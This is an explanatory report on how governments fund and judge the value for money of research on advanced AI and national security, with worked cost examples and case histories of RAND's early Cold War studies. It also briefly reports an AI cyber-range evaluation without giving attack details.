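# Public funding of research on the strategic implications of advanced AI and its value for money

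## What governments buy and how value for money is defined

Governments pay for research on how advanced artificial intelligence could affect the balance of military power, national security and agreements between states. Part of the money buys tests of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The rest buys strategic policy research, which is meant to inform a state's choices on security, defence and relations with other states. Britain set up its testing body, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), in 2023, and the United States has a counterpart. Governments have paid scientists and analysts for strategic advice since the 1940s, and most of the evidence on whether such money is well spent comes from that earlier work.

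If a defence ministry asks for money to study whether AI will make its nuclear deterrent easier to attack, the finance ministry will want to know what the country would gain that it would not get without the study, and whether that is worth more than the next funding request. Officials can at least count the crossings on a bridge, but for a study they first have to settle what sort of thing they are buying, because a laboratory measurement, a judgement about how a rival would behave and a method for inspecting data centres go wrong in different ways.

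### Tests, strategic analysis and arms control research

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, especially in dangerous fields such as cyberattack or weapons. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one that uses Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built without deliberately planting a way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the American security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. AISI gave each model a computer connected to the network, no login credentials and the single objective of gaining administrative control of the company's research systems.

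Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The test conditions matter when interpreting AISI's measurement. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a mistake in a router's settings gave the models an easier start than the builders intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

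Strategic analysis addresses questions that such a test leaves open. A government that knows a model can break into a well-defended network still does not know whether a rival's possession of it would shift the balance of power, weaken a threat of retaliation or push leaders in a crisis to act sooner. In the United States, a centre within NIST, the federal standards agency, does some of this work. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the centre's duties assessing American and adversary systems and the state of international competition. In 2026 the centre, then still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June.

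The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to measure the same competition. It found that recent open models, including GLM-5.2, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. This finding is useful, but it is only the first step towards advice on deterrence. Someone still has to use history, war games and judgement to argue what a government should do about the gap, and that argument can't be confirmed by repeating an experiment.

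Arms control research covers what states could agree to and how each could check that the others were complying (verification). In the 1960s, for example, the US Defense Department funded seismology research under a programme named Vela Uniform to tell underground nuclear explosions from earthquakes. An equivalent for AI would let inspectors confirm, without seeing the owner's code, that a data centre had not trained a model above an agreed size. A government that funds such work gets an instrument or procedure that it may never use, because its main use depends on other governments agreeing to negotiate.

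### Who should pay

The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), the official guidance on judging proposals before approving them, requires officials to explain why businesses, households and charities cannot achieve the intended outcome themselves. For research of this kind, the usual explanation is that it is a public good, meaning that its provider cannot keep non-payers from using it and that one person can use it without leaving less for others. National security is the standard example. If a study lowers the risk of war, people who paid nothing for it gain as much safety as those who did, so no private buyer has reason to pay what it is worth.

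The same reasoning applies between states, which makes arms control research hard for any one treasury to justify. A workable inspection method would protect people everywhere. But the UK government counts only effects on UK residents in its appraisals, with exceptions such as foreign aid, so it leaves out most of a treaty's benefit. Each government then has a reason to wait for another to fund the work.

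Secrecy is a more practical reason for governments to fund some of this research. A study of whether AI could help a rival find missile submarines needs data on how much noise the submarines make, which no navy will give a charity. CAISI's duties include working with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on tests and testing methods, which an outside group could do only on the agencies' terms.

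Developers testing their own models also know that an alarming result may delay a launch and that an impressive one may attract customers. Outside readers cannot tell which consideration weighed more. State testers don't face that conflict, but their independence is limited. NIST describes the centre's agreements with developers as voluntary, and AISI also relies on developers' cooperation for access to models before launch.

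Against all this stands a serious opposing case. Leading laboratories already test their own models for dangerous capabilities, and they have reasons to, since a model that helps criminals is bad for business. Philanthropy has paid for strategic analysis as well; a grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy started Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019. If private money would have come anyway, a public grant merely takes its place. (How much private money there is, and for what, is a matter of budgets.)

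Sceptics also doubt that the state is a good judge of research. Officials can favour questions whose answers will suit their minister, and a contractor who embarrasses the ministry may not get another contract. The duties of America's CAISI give this worry some substance. Besides testing, it is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and to help ensure American dominance of international standards, so it too has an interest in the answers. State experts also don't always foresee what is coming. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, Engadget reported, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." But AISI's own test exposed the error, which should count in its favour, and a private tester might have guessed no better.

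The objections are strongest for unclassified tests that a developer would run anyway. They are weaker for comparisons between rival firms, which no single firm can credibly make, and weaker still for classified analysis. The private incentive looks weakest for verification, since few companies will pay to develop ways to inspect themselves, though a laboratory that wants its competitors held to the same limits might contribute.

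### Economy, efficiency and effectiveness

Audit offices use standard terms to judge past spending. *General principles*, part of a guide from the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, gives three criteria. Economy means minimising the cost of the resources used, efficiency is the relationship between the output and the resources used to produce it, and effectiveness is the relationship between the intended and the actual results. INTOSAI's *Central Concepts for Performance Auditing* (2019), guidance from the international association of state audit offices, bases its definition of performance auditing on the same criteria. The overall verdict, according to the National Audit Office's *What is a value for money study?* (2016), depends on whether a department made "the optimal use of resources to achieve the intended outcomes".

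A study can meet some criteria for value for money and fail others. In a hypothetical case, a navy must decide in March whether to refit its missile submarines. The defence ministry budgets £800,000 for a study of whether AI-assisted search at sea could detect the submarines, and asks for eight war games and a final report by February. The study uses the planned 800 days of analysts' time.

| Criterion | Plan | Outcome | Score |
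|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | £1,000 per analyst-day | £900 per analyst-day, £720,000 in all | Good |
| Efficiency | Eight war games at £100,000 each | Six war games at £120,000 each | Poor |
| Effectiveness | Report in February, in time for the March decision | Report in May | Failed |

The ministry paid low rates for its analysts but got too little work out of them, and their report arrived two months after the decision it was meant to inform. A review that looked only at the budget would have found a 10 per cent saving.

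The score for effectiveness depends on the objectives the ministry set at the start. Had it set out only to "hold at least five war games on AI and submarines", the project would have counted as a success despite the late report. Auditors have limited power to object, because under section 6 of the *National Audit Act 1983* the head of the National Audit Office may examine economy, efficiency and effectiveness but may not question the merits of a department's policy objectives. Poor objectives therefore have to be corrected when officials draft the proposal. The UK government asks officials to frame objectives as outcomes where they can, with a time limit and some means of measurement.

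Value-for-money audits have critics even when the objectives are good. Benamraoui (2022), in *VfM audit and the UK public sector*, examined reports on the National Health Service and the police and argued that such audits, in their current form, fail to capture the state of the organisations. Research advice is probably harder to audit, because auditors can count the patients a hospital treats or the calls a police force answers, while a team advising on deterrence produces only a handful of documents a year.

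### What would have happened anyway

Suppose the submarine study had arrived in February and the navy chose the refit in March. The study would look effective, but whether it achieved anything depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the spending. British appraisers call this "business as usual", and to estimate it they have to work out what public bodies, firms and individuals would have done with the money and plans they already had. Deadweight is the part of a result that would have happened anyway, and additionality is the part that would not have happened without the public money.

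If the navy's own engineers were already going to recommend the refit, the £720,000 study provided little beyond reassurance. If they would have recommended it a year later, the study brought the recommendation forward by a year. If they would have advised against it, the study gets the credit or blame for the whole difference between the two outcomes. The UK government warns appraisers that exaggerating the dangers of business as usual makes intervention look too attractive. This is an easy mistake to make about AI and war, where the dangers people describe are very large and nobody can check them in advance.

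Zero Energy shows that only a narrow part of a real result can be additional. After the test, the NCSC urged organisations to reassess their resilience, take old systems offline and treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. Haigh said that the urgency was new but the advice was not. OpenAI, which made the models, could presumably have learned much the same about them by itself. AISI therefore added urgency and an assessment from a tester that does not sell the models. That may still be worth a good deal if organisations act sooner because of it.

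### Why this research is hard to value

These bodies mostly advise, so unlike regulators they cannot usually cite a rule they made as their result. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers and wants to contribute expertise to shared standards. Any benefit from a finding depends on people who are free to ignore it and will usually have heard other advice too. British guidance gives a comparable example from railways. Officials appraising a signalling system should not try to assign it a share of the railway's benefits, because track, stations and signals produce those benefits only together. Much the same applies to a verification study that feeds into a treaty.

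The best outcome of this research may be that something, such as a war, does not happen. This is hard to measure, because there is no event to count and the peace could have many other causes. The UK government classes effects on national security as generally "unmonetisable", meaning that officials cannot express them in pounds. When the main benefits are of this kind, officials following its guidance cost the options and describe the benefits in numbers or words. This helps them choose between two studies of the same question, but it helps much less in deciding whether to buy either one. For that, a ministry needs at least a rough estimate of how much a better policy decision would be worth.

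The need for secrecy is one reason governments fund this research, but it also makes the research harder to check. NIST assigns CAISSI the lead on unclassified evaluations, so published results cover only part of the American work. The unpublished part may contain the most valuable findings, or weak ones that no outside expert has been able to challenge.

Findings also go out of date, some very quickly. British appraisals normally cover ten years, and those for research and development can cover more than 60. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy network, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The network was still useful because it separated the two newest models from GPT-5.6 Sol, and AISI plans to try other companies' models on it. But a range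 that the best models always solve can no longer measure further improvement among them, so AISI will have to pay for a harder one. Verification research probably ages more slowly. Seismologists' methods for recognising underground explosions remain useful for as long as governments want to detect them.

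## Finding out what is spent and who else would pay

The cost of this research should be easier to establish than its benefit, because someone has to authorise the payments. But public sources give three different figures for the funding that CAISI, America's main testing body, had in fiscal 2026, the government year that ended in September.

### Budgets of the testing bodies

The lowest figure for the centre's annual funding is $10 million. Federal Budget IQ, which tracks American federal spending, quotes instructions from Congress that NIST spend "up to" that much through the centre, out of at least $55 million for AI research, so NIST could spend less. NIST (2026) used $11.0 million in its budget slides as the centre's starting point for the following year. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the total at about $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million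 loan, covering two years, from a federal technology fund. The government made that loan for a narrower purpose, before the centre took on its present duties.

Funding also arrives late. Gates and Szakal (2026) reported in *NIST Budget Update* that the executive branch was still reviewing NIST's fiscal 2026 spending plan on 27 March, almost six months into the fiscal year.

For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $28.0 million for the centre by NIST's count, or $27 million by IFP's. The same request would increase the centre's funding but cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. In June 2026 a House committee approved Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorisation only permits the funding, and Congress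 would still have to provide the money in a separate appropriation.

Britain spends much more. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the annual budget of its British counterpart, which implies roughly $80 million for AISI. This is hard to check against the British accounts. The National Audit Office's *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology 2024-25* (2025) places AISI under the department's director general for AI, but divides the core department's £3.1 billion of spending among broad aims such as "science and research", with no separate entry for the institute. The department as a whole also spent £735.5 million less than its estimate that year, largely because exchange rates moved, so even a published budget would not show what AISI actually spent.

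IFP claims that America would spend $850 million a year if it gave its testing centre the same share of government spending as Britain does. That looks too high. The American federal budget is roughly four times Britain's, so the equivalent of Britain's $80 million institute would be nearer $320 million. IFP may have started from a larger British figure.

Other countries' bodies are harder to compare because they do different jobs. The EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act as well as studying models, and Japan's institute sits inside an existing government technology agency. When Canada launched its institute in 2024, it promised C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year. In US dollars that is somewhat less than CAISI's appropriation, but Canada has only about an eighth of the US population.

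Staff numbers need the same caution as budgets. The Pentagon has had an office overseeing its responsible use of AI since 2022, with ten authorised posts. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that Congress's auditors had found only three of them filled by February 2026. A cost estimate based on the authorised posts would have overstated the office's staff more than threefold.

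| Body | Period | Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Ceiling set by Congress | Federal Budget IQ |
| CAISI | Fiscal 2026 | About $15 million | Appropriation plus half the loan | IFP |
| CAISI | Fiscal 2027 | $28.0 million | Request to Congress | NIST |
| AISI | 2026 | About $80 million | Eight times CAISI's $10 million | ABC News |
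| Pentagon responsible-AI office | February 2026 | 3 of 10 posts | Staff in place | Oliverio |

### Committees and strategy studies

Strategic studies are harder to cost than tests because they rarely have their own budget line. Ministries buy them through general research contracts, universities win grants for them under headings such as political science, and commissions borrow staff. SCSP (2024), an American think tank concerned with technological competition, complained that even spending on AI research as a whole has no standardised, timely and accurate reporting. Congress often passes its budgets late, which makes spending on individual programmes even harder to track.

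When an agency publishes no total, a reviewer can estimate one from its list of awards. *Trust Issues*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), did this for technical research at the National Science Foundation. FAS searched the foundation's database for computing grants that mentioned AI and found close to 1,000 a year for 2018 to 2022. It drew 100 at random from each year, read the titles and abstracts, and sorted the grants by subject. It estimated that 10 to 15 per cent of the AI money went to work on making systems trustworthy.

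The same method would work less well for strategy studies, which are probably much rarer. If one grant in a hundred were a study of AI and deterrence, a random sample of 100 grants would include none more than a third of the time. A reviewer would do better to search for the subject directly and read every result. Even then, the total would leave out classified contracts, and a project's purpose is not always clear from its abstract.

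The Pentagon's committee on advanced AI has no identifiable budget. Congress ordered its creation in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 (text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are to lead it, alongside the holders of 11 other named posts. The members must study how AI may develop towards artificial general intelligence, how adversaries may use it and how the department should respond. They must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and the unclassified part of the report must be public. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

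Its status is uncertain. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public evidence as of 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon had set it up by the 1 April deadline or that its members had met. The law does not require the Pentagon to announce either, so the lack of public evidence proves little. In March Senator Jim Banks asked the Pentagon to brief congressional staff on its plans.

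Congress gave the committee no staff or money of its own, and Basumallik and colleagues worry that its senior members will hand the work to subordinates with less authority. Spending would then be low, but so might the quality of the work. The government would also give up whatever else those subordinates would have done, which won't appear in any accounts.

The newer "Super Intelligence Force" poses the same difficulty. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported its creation in October. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its members have 120 days to report to the president on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. The White House had released few details, and press accounts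 gave no budget. Its members include the vice president and the defence secretary, so other departments will presumably pay for most of its work.

A reviewer who added a renamed body's spending to that of its predecessor would count the same money twice. The Pentagon announced in November that its chief AI office had become the Super Intelligence Office, and The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported that the office's programmes would continue without interruption.

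Staff transfers cause a related problem. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior officials from the testing centre, by then renamed CAISI, to the White House. If the Commerce Department keeps paying them, the centre's accounts will include the salaries of people it no longer directs. If the White House pays them, the centre could have the same budget but three fewer senior officials.

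### Building a full cost

The full cost of a study includes everything the country gives up for it, including things nobody is billed for. The hypothetical submarine study, for which the navy's ministry paid £720,000, illustrates the calculation. The sums added to that payment are invented, but the multiplier for staff is not.

To calculate spending, the reviewer starts with the grant or contract and checks what it covers. A contractor's daily rate usually includes office costs and sometimes computing, so counting these again would inflate the total.

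The next cost is government staff lent to the project. They cost more than their salaries because they also need pensions, buildings and support. IFP multiplies salaries by 1.8, a ratio it took from NIST's accounts, so a senior specialist paid $195,200 costs about $350,000. If the navy lends the study one full-time officer for a year on £60,000, the same multiplier gives a cost of £108,000.

Computing often costs less than people expect. At the median price, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts on AISI's Zero Energy network would have cost about $2,000, far less than the staff time spent building the network. Computing costs rise when testers try many ways of drawing out a model's full ability, or when they train models themselves. The submarine study uses £25,000 of computing to run AI models in its war games.

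Access to models may cost the ministry nothing, but if a developer's engineers spend 20 days preparing a special version, their time is valued at £20,000 in the table. The greater risk is that the developer refuses or delays access. According to IFP, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends America's critical infrastructure, still had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos weeks after its release. Since developers grant access voluntarily, a sensible plan includes a second model in case access to the first never comes.

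Security clearance requires spending on vetting and secure rooms, and it delays work while analysts wait to be cleared. Suppose four analysts each wait 20 working days to see the noise data, and the ministry pays half of each analyst's £900 daily rate to keep them available. The wait costs £36,000, and vetting and a secure room add £14,000. A clearance lasts for years, so if the same people will work on other studies, the ministry should charge only a share of the vetting to this one.

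Some studies don't need classified information. Jeff Alstott, founding director of RAND's Center for Technology and Security Policy, told ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter, that intelligence changes the conclusions on some topics but not on others. Before the ministry pays for a whole team to get security clearances, an official who already has one could check whether classified information would change the study's conclusions.

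The last item is the time officials spend writing the specification, choosing the contractor, attending the war games, reading drafts and briefing the minister. Eighty days at £600 a day comes to £48,000.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | 800 analyst-days at £900 | £720,000 |
| Staff lent by the navy | £60,000 salary × 1.8 | £108,000 |
| Computing | AI models in war games | £25,000 |
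| Model access | 20 days of the developer's time | £20,000 |
| Security clearance | Waiting time, vetting and secure room | £50,000 |
| Officials' time | 80 days at £600 | £48,000 |
| Full cost | | £971,000 |

The study costs 35 per cent more than its contract. Its six war games cost about £162,000 each, rather than the £120,000 implied by the contract, so a review based on the contract alone would have made a project that already scored poorly for efficiency look more efficient than it was.

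For real programmes, several of these figures are missing. IFP's cost model for CAISI has entries for staff, overheads, contracts and computing, but none for model access, clearances or the time of officials elsewhere. It also assumes that the departments responsible for energy and homeland security will help to build tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, and they would pay for their share from their own budgets. The cost of classified testing is a larger gap, because governments do not publish it.

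A good way to deal with a missing figure is to give a low and a high estimate and see whether the decision changes between them. If officials' time on the submarine study cost between £20,000 and £150,000, the full cost would be between £943,000 and £1,073,000. A minister would probably make the same choice at either price. Access to a model could matter more, because without it the war games might not happen.

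### The price of one F-35A

Advocates of a bigger CAISI often give a comparison instead of a full cost. After the release of Claude Mythos in 2026, IFP wrote that the government could gain the capacity to anticipate and respond to advanced AI for the cost of a single F-35A fighter, and called this "an exceptional return on investment". It meant $84 million a year, which is more than five times what IFP thinks CAISI has. That would fund an enlarged centre able to carry out every task the administration's AI Action Plan gives it on preparing for advanced AI. A limited version, able to run basic evaluations and set baseline standards, would cost $26 million.

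IFP calculated the larger figure by first costing each task. Bringing expertise into government would cost $3.5 million, developing evaluations and standards $24.6 million, monitoring AI and running the evaluations $13.7 million, and sharing findings and working with industry and other countries $10.2 million. These tasks add up to $52 million, and support staff, overheads, contracts and computing account for the other $32 million. IFP sets computing at 8 per cent of staff and overhead costs, or about $5.7 million. The total implies a staff of about 185.

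The estimate is a reasonable start, but its precision is misleading. IFP's summary says the centre would need "at least" $84 million, while its appendix says "up to" $84 million. IFP also expects the tests to run for many years before they need major updates, freeing the engineers who built them for other work. Zero Energy did not last that long, and if other tests become outdated as quickly, a centre will have to keep paying people to build new ones.

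The aircraft is also an imprecise measure. IFP used the flyaway cost, which covers the aircraft but not spare parts, training or upkeep. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Lockheed officials expected later jets to be more capable and more expensive, possibly above $100 million each. A government buys a jet once, but the $84 million would recur every year, so an enlarged CAISI would cost $840 million over ten years.

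That correction alone would be unfair, because a jet also costs money every year. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Office Seeks to Clarify $2.1 Trillion Cost Ahead of Budget Release* gives the Pentagon's estimate of $2.1 trillion for developing, buying and sustaining the aircraft from 1994 to 2088. This comes to about $855 million for each of the 2,456 American jets. That overstates the cost of one American jet because the estimate includes partner countries' spending, but the true figure is clearly far above the flyaway price. The lifetime cost of one F-35 might therefore fund the enlarged centre for several years.

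Whatever the sum comes to, it shows only that the United States can afford the centre. IFP adds, correctly, that $84 million is a little under one hour of the defence department's budget, but the same is true of any $84 million programme, including one that achieves nothing. To show that the larger centre would be worth the money, IFP would have to say which decisions it would improve, by how much, and whether another fighter would add less to national security.

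The comparison also obscures the choice Congress faces. The administration has already asked for roughly the limited version, so the question is what another $56 million a year would buy. IFP says it would pay for more frequent and thorough evaluations, closer work with the intelligence agencies, and help in setting up a centre where companies share reports of AI-enabled attacks. Congress could value these separately, and might well want only some of them.

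### Who else would pay

Some strategic research on AI has no government client. In August 2026 the American research institute RAND published *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design for data centres that could protect AI models from the most capable hostile states. According to the report, RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology started the work independently and paid for it with "income from operations and gifts and grants from philanthropic supporters".

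If a ministry had offered RAND a grant for that report, it might have got nothing extra, because RAND was willing to do the work anyway. But RAND earns part of its income from government contracts, so the "income from operations" that funded the report may have come partly from taxpayers. Private money may also depend on earlier public money, if the institute could not keep its specialists without government work.

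Deadweight raises the cost of each study gained. Suppose a ministry spends £1 million on ten studies at £100,000 each, and a foundation would have paid for two of them. Two more go to researchers who drop other useful studies to write them. The country gains six studies, at about £167,000 each. The foundation still has the £200,000 it did not spend and may use it for something else useful. If so, the ministry has in effect paid for the foundation's next grants, which it may not have wanted to do.

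Philanthropic funding can raise concerns about donors' influence on policy. In 2023 Politico reported that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, and that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Critics objected that donors preoccupied with catastrophic risks from AI were buying influence over federal policy. RAND denied that its funders had steered its advice. It also routinely states in its reports that they undergo "rigorous peer review" and do not necessarily reflect the opinions of its clients and sponsors.

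Peer review is a good answer to the charge that donors dictate conclusions, but a weaker answer to the worry that they choose the questions, because reviewers see only the reports that were funded. The funding notice on the data-centre report does not name the donors, so readers cannot use it to judge their interests. Government clients choose questions too. A ministry that wants to balance donors' influence should pay for research on subjects they neglect, because adding money to the subjects they favour would achieve little.

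Alstott's description of his centre suggests how to find those subjects. He told ChinaTalk that the team, which has between 50 and 100 people, had repeatedly dropped topics once "a bunch of other think tanks" took them up. It also tries to predict what policymakers will ask in six months or six years and to have the answer ready. One such study, which ranked energy policies by how much electricity each could free for AI data centres, took about a year.

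If that is how RAND behaves, public money adds most at the beginning, before others arrive, and a grant to keep a team on a crowded subject adds little. But Alstott has an interest in presenting his centre as a pioneer, and a subject can be crowded with weak work. RAND's clearances also let it answer questions that most other think tanks cannot. A ministry could test the claim by asking applicants who else is working on the question, which funders they have approached, and what they would do if it refused them. The best evidence would come later, from checking whether the studies it refused to fund appeared anyway.

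CAISI may also attract private money. IFP supports a bill to create a NIST foundation, through which companies and philanthropists could pay for fellowships and joint projects at CAISI. ABC News reported that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. OpenAI may value an independent assessment of its models, or it may prefer that taxpayers pay for testing. A foundation could relieve the public budget, but if the laboratories gave heavily to it, CAISI would depend on the firms it tests, which would make its comparisons of them less trustworthy.

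IFP's other suggestions would redirect public money to CAISI. The Commerce Department could shift funds from elsewhere in NIST, use an account for one-off expenses, or let other agencies buy evaluations from CAISI. Whether the country got more testing overall would depend on what the other laboratories and agencies stopped doing to pay for it.

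## Tracing a study to a decision

The hypothetical submarine study cost £971,000 in full, but judging its value for money requires knowing whether the navy acted differently because of it. Finding out involves reconstructing the decision from dated documents and from the recollections of people who may remember their own part most clearly. The most useful cases are from the 1940s to the 1960s, because governments have since declassified many of the papers and historians have had time to argue about them.

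### Five steps

A reviewer can work through any case in the same order.

1. Name the decision as a choice between options by a particular person or office. "Nuclear strategy" is too vague. "Whether B-47 bombers should fly from overseas bases in wartime" will do.
2. Date the study and the choice. What counts is the day the decision-makers first heard the findings, which may be a year before publication. A study cannot have caused a choice that came before it.
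3. Find out who read it. Briefing records and distribution lists help, but a written reply is better evidence, because its author had to understand the findings in order to answer them.
4. List the rival explanations, such as other studies, new intelligence, a budget cut or a general who already wanted the same thing.
5. Ask what the office would have chosen otherwise. The plan in force before the study is the place to start, with an allowance for changes already under way.

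The reviewer also has to decide what kind of influence to look for. Direct use means a study changes a particular decision, as it would if the navy refitted its submarines because of the war games. Conceptual use means a study changes how officials think about a problem without settling a particular decision. The navy might reject the refit as too expensive but begin to ask how well every later submarine design would hide from an AI-assisted search. In the long run, that could matter more than the refit. Conceptual use is also easy to claim and hard to disprove, so a reviewer should ask for a visible change, such as a new test that designs must pass.

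Saying that a study caused a decision is a stronger claim than saying it contributed to one. A study caused a decision if, with everything else the same, the decision would have gone the other way without it. It contributed if it was one of several influences that were enough only together, or if the decision was made earlier or designed better because of it.

*The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997) describes a study that seems to have contributed to a decision. In early 1954 the RAND analyst Bruno Augenstein argued that hydrogen bombs would soon be so powerful that an intercontinental missile could miss its target by some distance and still destroy it. His report played an important part in the work of the Teapot Committee, which recommended that the United States develop such a missile at once. But Augenstein relied on other people's secret data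 about the bomb. If RAND and the weapons scientists each claimed the whole benefit of the missile programme, a reviewer who accepted both claims would count it twice.

### The bomber comparison

RAND began in 1946 as a project inside Douglas Aircraft. General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, wanted scientists to keep helping with military planning as they had during the war, and the contract promised him "independent objective analyses". By 1948 Douglas had decided that advising the Air Force made it harder to sell it aircraft, and RAND became a separate non-profit organisation with the help of a loan from the Ford Foundation. The Air Force remained RAND's main source of money until 1962.

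RAND's staff hoped to build a complete science of warfare using systems analysis, a method that compares whole combinations of weapons, bases and tactics by what each would cost and achieve. Edwin Paxson led the first large systems analysis, which studied how best to bomb the Soviet Union. According to Hounshell, his team made calculations for more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs, and finished soon after the Americans discovered in 1949 that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. The team recommended a huge fleet of cheap, mass-produced bombers of the Second World War type.

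The Air Force rejected the study. The decision (which bomber to build next) and the readers (senior officers) are easy to identify. Most of the officers were pilots, and they hated the result because they wanted a faster, higher-flying aircraft. A reviewer might attribute the rejection to professional vanity, which was probably part of the reason.

But the study was also bad. Paxson's team looked for the most damage per dollar in a single strike and ignored how few atomic bombs the United States could make. Each time the Soviets shot down a cheap bomber, the United States would also have lost a scarce bomb. If the officers had followed the study's advice, it would have scored well for direct use but left the country with the wrong aircraft. A programme that reports only whether officials used its studies, and not whether the studies did any good, can look better than it is.

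The cost of the failure is unclear, because the Air Force paid RAND for a continuing programme rather than for each study. RAND then reviewed its methods at length, failed again with a large study of air defence, and decided to concentrate on smaller problems where an answer might be very valuable. One of these was where to base bombers. A fair estimate of what that study cost would include some of the cost of the two failures that led to it.

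### The air-base study

The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated America's nuclear bombers, kept most of them at home in peacetime. If war came, it planned to send its medium bombers, chiefly some 1,600 B-47s, to bases overseas. The B-47 could attack targets up to 1,750 nautical miles away without refuelling, but the Soviet industrial heartland was at least 3,300 miles from the nearest bases in the United States. The bombers therefore had to take off from closer bases or refuel on the way.

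*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) compared four ways of basing US bombers, using the same aircraft in each. It estimated the cost of whole campaigns, including the bombers that the Soviet Union would destroy on the ground and in the air.

| Where the bombers operate | Cost of destroying the same targets | Danger on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Overseas bases near the Soviet Union | Moderate against 30 Soviet bombs, very high against 120 | Very high |
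| Overseas bases farther back | The worst of the four | Little or no lower |
| American bases, refuelling in the air | Very high | Low, given warning |
| American bases, refuelling on the ground overseas | The lowest | Low, given warning |

Refuelling in the air was expensive because tankers burn fuel too, and a long flight needs several of them. Extending a B-47's reach to 3,600 nautical miles tripled the cost of the system, and extending it to 5,200 increased the cost tenfold. In one comparison, a campaign that relied on tankers cost 3.2 times as much as one that used ground refuelling. An overseas base that only refuelled bombers added about 15 per cent to the three-year cost of a B-47 wing, excluding the cost of defending the base. Operating from full bases overseas added more than 50 per cent.

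The finding on vulnerability mattered most. With the defences planned for 1956, a surprise strike with 120 atomic bombs on bases in the United States could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers. With adequate warning, the loss fell below 20 per cent because crews could fly the aircraft away. Crews overseas usually could not, because five-sixths of the planned bases there lay within 100 miles of the sea, where warning would be short. A few bombs per base would destroy most of the force. A bomber that stopped for fuel at a base near the Soviet Union would be on the ground for only two or three hours, so an attacker would probably find the base empty.

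The report appeared in April 1954, after the Air Force had changed some of its plans. A reviewer who used that date would conclude that the study came too late. RAND gave a fuller chronology in a follow-up, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer 1951 | RAND starts work on questions from the Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters staff |
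| 1952 | General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, asks for faster results |
| March 1953 | RAND issues a summary and briefs the Air Staff and several commands |
| September 1953 | An Air Force committee reports on the Air Staff's own analysis of the study |
| April 1954 | The full report appears |

The order of events is consistent with influence. The evidence about who read the work is also unusually good, because the head of the service had asked for it and his staff analysed it in writing. RAND also had regular access to such people. In a Columbia University oral history, an interviewee who had attended the briefings recalled that officers from the very top of the Air Force attended too.

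The rival explanations are also good, and Wohlstetter and colleagues gave the best one. They wrote that SAC's basing plan was changing because the Soviet Union had more nuclear weapons, and that the plan was moving closer to the system they preferred. The Air Force already planned to operate its heavy bombers in a broadly similar way. It had recently adopted refuelling bases for some of its medium bombers, and most of the regions RAND wanted to use were already on its list of overseas sites.

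Other analysts had worked on the same danger. RAND's *The Cost of Decreasing Vulnerability of Air Bases by Dispersal* (1952) separately estimated the cost of one remedy, and in February 1953 the Air Defense Command finished its own study of defending the United States against air attack. Any of this work could have led the Air Force to the same decision, and it could also be why officers were ready to believe RAND.

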